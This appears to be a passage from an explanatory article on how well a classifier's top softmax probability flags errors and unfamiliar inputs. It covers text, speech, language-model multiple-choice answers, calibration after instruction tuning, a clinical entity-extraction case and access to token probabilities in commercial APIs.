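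Many users want the system to refuse both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, so the question that Li and colleagues call wrong is close to the one that matters to them. Yang and colleagues tested scores on this combined task. With ImageNet-OOD as the source of new objects, the MCP had an AUROC of 86.9 percent, ahead of the maximum logit (84.1), the energy score (83.1), ViM (82.5) and the Mahalanobis score (65.9). It also came first in their four other tests of this task. Jaeger and colleagues' results on new classes were more mixed, but their tests left out the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

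Yang and colleagues explain how the maximum logit can be better than the MCP at detecting new classes but worse at detecting misclassified images. The two scores ranked new objects almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked misclassified images of familiar classes higher in confidence. This helps separate familiar classes from new ones but makes wrong answers harder to catch. It can happen when a second class also has a high logit. With logits of (4, 4, 0), for example, the second 4 lowers the MCP but leaves the maximum logit unchanged.

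This defence does not apply when a user needs to know why the system refused an input, for example to collect examples of a new species. It also fails where the ranking is reversed, as on the tissue images. Even on ordinary photographs, if 50 of every 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones, about 33 of the 50 would get through at the average rate found by Li and colleagues. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that other scores computed from a finished classifier also tend to stop improving when unfamiliar objects closely resemble known ones, so replacing the MCP may not help with the hardest cases.

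A user can also add a second score to the MCP. Ray and Srivastava report that Xia and Bouganis observed that many scores that beat the MCP on unfamiliar inputs are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xia and Bouganis's method, softmax information retaining combination (SIRC), supplements the softmax confidence with other information about the input. Across various datasets and networks, it matched or beat the MCP at accepting correct answers while refusing both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs.

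## Evidence from text, speech and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but a softmax works the same way on text and speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MCP on both in 2016. It detected noisy speech almost perfectly in one test, but in another it barely distinguished words in blogs from words in a newspaper. The MCP is harder to apply to language models because their softmax assigns probabilities to pieces of words, not to whole answers.

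### Reviews, news stories and parts of speech

The simplest text classifier in the 2016 tests classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It represents each word by 50 numbers, averages these over the review and feeds the average to a two-class softmax. Other classifiers sort newsgroup messages or Reuters news stories by subject. Two taggers, one trained on the Wall Street Journal and the other on tweets, label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb.

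| Task | Test error (%) | Mean MCP on wrong answers (%) | AUROC for error detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9 | 74 | 82 |
| Newsgroup messages, 15 subjects | 7.3 | 53 | 89 |
| Reuters stories, 6 subjects | 2.5 | 77 | 89 |
| Reuters stories, 40 subjects | 7.6 | 62 | 91 |
| Parts of speech, Wall Street Journal | 3.7 | 71 | 96 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6 | 69 | 89 |

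The MCP was least reliable on film reviews. Its AUROC there was 82 percent, compared with 87 percent on CIFAR-100 photographs, even though the CIFAR-100 network made more errors.

For OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the classifiers text from another source or on subjects that they had left out of training.

| Training text | Unfamiliar text | Mean MCP (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62 | 95 |
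| Film reviews | Snippets by professional critics | 63 | 94 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65 | 75 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other subjects | 72 | 92 |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | 47 | 95 |
| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 81 | 80 |
| Wall Street Journal | Blogs | 93 | 61 |

The film-review classifier had lower confidence on product reviews (62 percent) than on the film reviews it misclassified (74 percent). The digit classifier, however, had higher confidence on Gaussian noise than on the digits it misclassified. The MCP for unfamiliar inputs can therefore be higher or lower than the MCP for mistakes.

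The tagger's average MCP on blogs was 93 percent, higher than the digit classifier's 91 percent on noise. The tagger's high confidence is less clearly a fault, because every word in a blog has a correct part of speech and the tagger may have labelled most of them correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not give its accuracy on blogs. They note that blogs are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are, and that they tested each word separately. A "the" in a blog looks much like a "the" in a newspaper, so even a good detector would struggle to tell them apart.

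### Speech with background noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained two networks to recognise the individual sounds of speech. They mixed the test recordings with eight kinds of real background noise, such as traffic and restaurant chatter, but kept the noise quiet enough that a person could still hear the speakers clearly.

One recogniser is a recurrent network that reads a recording step by step in both directions. For most time steps it outputs a "blank" symbol, meaning no new sound, and it outputs symbols for sounds only in brief spikes. The blank therefore usually has the highest probability in both clean and noisy speech. To get a useful score, Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the blank's logit and computed the softmax over the remaining symbols.

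Suppose, for example, that the logits at one step of a clean recording are 8 for the blank, 3 for "s" and 2 for "z", and noise raises the logit for "z" to 3. The MCP falls from 0.73 to 0.50 if the blank is excluded, but only from 0.991 to 0.987 if it is included. With the blank excluded, the AUROC for telling noisy speech from clean speech was between 98 and 100 percent for all eight kinds of noise. It was 85 percent for Chinese speech given to a recogniser trained on English.

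The other recogniser is a fully connected network that identifies the sound at the centre of 11 short slices of audio. Its MCP detected the same kinds of noise much less well, with AUROCs from 68 to 94 percent, averaging 80. The noise barely affected this network's accuracy, raising its error rate from 29.7 percent on the ordinary test recordings to 30.4 percent on the distorted ones, but in the recurrent network it more than doubled the number of corrections needed to turn the output into the right sequence of sounds.

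Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the fully connected network's softmax barely indicated the noise because the network's classifications had hardly worsened. The MCP seems to respond to a change in the input mainly when the change disrupts classification. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the two networks also differ in structure and in how much of a recording they use at once. The fully connected network still contained information about the noise, since an abnormality module like the one for digits, trained only on artificial hiss and rumble, detected the real background noises with AUROCs of 95 to 100 percent.

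The MCP's insensitivity to harmless noise matters little to a user who only wants correct transcripts, but a technician who wants to know when a microphone is failing needs another score.

### What the top probability means in a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The classes are therefore tokens, often more than 100,000 of them, and the MCP measures the model's confidence in the next token, which can be very different from its confidence in an answer.

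Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Hamlet*, and it gives the first token "William" a probability of 0.50, "Shakespeare" 0.45 and "Christopher", for Christopher Marlowe, 0.05. If "William" always leads to "William Shakespeare", the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, but the MCP is 0.50 because two phrasings of that answer share the probability. The MCP can also overstate confidence. A model that begins every reply with "The author is" has an MCP close to 1 on its first token, even if it then spreads its probability over many names.

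Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply doesn't solve the problem, because the product is the probability of that exact wording and shrinks as the reply gets longer. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the product is about 0.60.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory of when a model's probabilities are calibrated over meanings rather than exact wordings, and tests it on many models. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated over meanings when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. On mathematics problems, they became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering.

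Step-by-step reasoning also changes what the MCP of the final answer means, because the softmax probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including the model's own reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is 12", the model will probably give "12" a very high probability in its final line, whether or not the reasoning is right.

For short factual answers, the first token that carries content can still be informative. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skipped spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" and measured how concentrated the probabilities were at the next position. Their score is one minus the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it is related to the MCP but not identical to it. They tested it with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections.

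The score predicted correct answers with an average AUROC of 82.0 percent. A method that needs much more computation, because it generates ten further answers and counts how many agree in meaning with the original, reached 79.3 percent. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and collection, which suggests that the score did about as well with a single pass. Gabriel and Wang warn that the score does not reliably catch falsehoods that a model states with high confidence.

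### Predicting correct answers to multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the phrasing problem because the answer is a single letter. If option B is Shakespeare, the token "B" gets the probability that would otherwise be split between the two phrasings.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five collections of such questions, using two wordings of the instructions. They let each model write its reply, found the answer letter in it and recorded the MCP at that position. The table gives averages for six of the models.

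| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC of the MCP (%) | AUROC of the maximum logit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 | – |

More accurate models tended to have a higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two. Mixtral is an exception, with fairly high accuracy but a low AUROC. The MCP did better than the maximum logit in 10 of the 12 models whose logits were available, as it does in most tests of error detection on images.

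Calibration did not improve in the same way. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and Plaut and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

The average AUROC also varied with the type of question. It was 71.9 percent on school science questions but only 57.9 percent on WinoGrande, a collection of deliberately ambiguous-looking sentences in which the model has to work out who or what is meant. Mistakes on WinoGrande were hard to detect even though the questions were not unusually hard to answer, since accuracy was similar to that on other collections.

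Plaut and colleagues then let the models decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −2. Under this scoring, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at two thirds. The models were overconfident, so the researchers instead chose a threshold for each model using 20 labelled questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

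The models in that study are now old, but the MCP is still a standard point of comparison. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses it as the main baseline on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions each.

Newer results on medical questions vary widely. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the top option's probability had an AUROC of 73.6 percent in English and 64.8 percent in Arabic for a Qwen model, and 61.5 and 59.5 percent for a Jais model. The questions differed between the languages, so language alone may not explain the gap. Even on the fifth of the questions where Jais was most confident, it got 43 percent wrong in English and 53 percent wrong in Arabic.

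Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option it receives instead of writing text. They used 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and English, and 52 harder patient descriptions, each with a list of possible diagnoses. The table compares the models' accuracy on the English version of the examination with the average probability they gave their chosen answers.

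| Model | Examination: accuracy (%) | Examination: mean probability (%) | Patients: accuracy (%) | Patients: mean probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7 | 91.4 | 63.5 | 70.3 |
| Clef | 93.0 | 91.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 |
| Jev | 91.9 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0 | 93.4 | 40.4 | 73.0 |

On the examination, Jev was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 91.6 percent. On the patient descriptions, it was overconfident by 16 points and its AUROC fell to 73.7 percent, while GPT-6 Luna's was 87.6 percent. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, 98.5 percent of Jev's remaining answers were correct on the examination, but only 11 of 13 were correct on the patient descriptions. With 52 cases, these figures are rough, and the providers may adjust the probabilities before returning them, so they may not be plain softmax outputs. Still, Jev's good calibration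 on the examination clearly did not carry over to the patient descriptions, even though both covered the same branch of medicine.

### The effect of training after pretraining

A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures how this training changes the probabilities that models assign to answer options. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects. It also tests the tuned versions with and without the chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant.

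| Model | Calibration error: base (%) | Tuned (%) | Tuned, chat format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. These calibration errors are computed from the probabilities of all four options, not only the largest, so they are not exactly those of the MCP.

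The training objective is a plausible cause of the change. Base models minimise cross-entropy on text, which rewards probabilities that match the true frequencies. Later training rewards responses that people or automatic judges prefer, and this reward does not require accurate probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier findings that automatic judges tend to favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also blames benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

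Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model a question with an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of the token for "true". This probability averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared in the user's message. Presenting answers as the user's lowered the calibration error by 9.8 points without retraining.

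The study did not measure ranking, so it does not show whether tuning also makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Plaut and colleagues found useful rankings in most of their chat models despite the overconfidence, which suggests that much of the information separating right answers from wrong ones survives tuning.

### Questions with no correct option

For a language model, a multiple-choice question whose options are all wrong is a closer match to Gaussian noise than a string of random characters is. The model has to choose an option when none is right, just as the digit classifier shown noise has to choose a digit when none fits. Almost anything could follow a string of random characters, so a low top probability would be correct there.

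Madrid-García and colleagues had 18 cases in which the list of diagnoses did not include the right one. They ran five models that return probabilities directly and four setups of text-writing models that stated their probabilities in words. In six of these nine setups, at least one wrong answer to the 18 cases had a probability of 0.90 or more. This shows that a threshold of 0.90 is not safe when the right answer may be missing, but it does not show how often the threshold fails.

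Adding "None of the above" to the list helped little. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases and Microsoft-Decision-1 in 3. Laya chose it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a correct diagnosis was available. The other setups never chose it in the 18 cases. The lack of a suitable class is therefore only part of the problem, since most of the models did not choose one when it was offered.

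### A case from clinical records

*Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) gives an applied example of a confident mistake. The paper's system searches doctors' notes for terms such as drug names and biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease). It uses BERT, a network that reads a whole passage and gives every token a softmax over three classes: beginning of a term, continuation of a term, or neither.

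In "Patient is treated for ER positive breast carcinoma", ER stands for estrogen receptor, and the system correctly marks it as a biomarker with a probability that rounds to 1. In "Patient reported severe chest pain admitted to ER", ER means emergency room, but the system marks it as a biomarker with a probability of 0.999. A threshold strict enough to reject the second ER would also reject many correct terms.

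The neighbouring words' probabilities did contain a clue. In the first sentence, "positive" had a 0.048 probability of continuing the term, and "breast" and "carcinoma" also had small nonzero probabilities. In the second sentence, the neighbours' probabilities all rounded to zero. Jiwani and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to recognise these patterns and discard doubtful terms. They then applied it to MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records that they had not used for training.

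| Type of term | Threshold on probability: correct / false terms removed (%) | Decision tree: correct / false terms removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 6 / 0 | 6 / 88 |
| Surgery | 1 / 32 | 2 / 55 |
| Drug names | 2 / 24 | 1 / 47 |
| Tumours | 0 / 41 | 2 / 87 |

For biomarkers, the threshold removed 6 percent of the correct terms and none of the false ones. The comparison favours the tree because the tree learned from thousands of labelled mistakes, while a threshold has only one number to adjust, and because medical experts had picked false terms that looked like real ones. On the hospital data used for training, the threshold lowered the combined score for precision and completeness on surgery terms from 0.927 to 0.904. A threshold of zero would have left the score unchanged, so the chosen threshold was not the best for those test data.

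Jiwani and colleagues attribute high confidence in weak predictions to the softmax. The ER example suggests that the network's features were at least as responsible, because they did not separate the abbreviation's two meanings. The softmax outputs still held useful information, but it was in the probabilities around the term rather than in the term's own MCP.

### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, but many commercial services withhold them. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Anthropic has never provided them, likely because the probabilities would help competitors train a copy of the model on its outputs.

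Google has become more restrictive about returning token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none although Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them. OpenAI has been less consistent. According to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, yet several developers obtained some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 by switching reasoning off.

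Services for questions with fixed answers are an exception. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of one, which runs on GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the service can estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose among set options or give a score.

A user without access to the softmax can ask a model to state its confidence in words. Gabriel and Wang found that in small models this was much less reliable than token probabilities, with an average AUROC of 70.0 percent against 82.0 percent. A stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, did better in the study by Madrid-García and colleagues. The probabilities it wrote out for the patient descriptions had an AUROC of 87.2 percent, almost the same as the 87.6 percent for the probabilities GPT-6 Luna returned directly.
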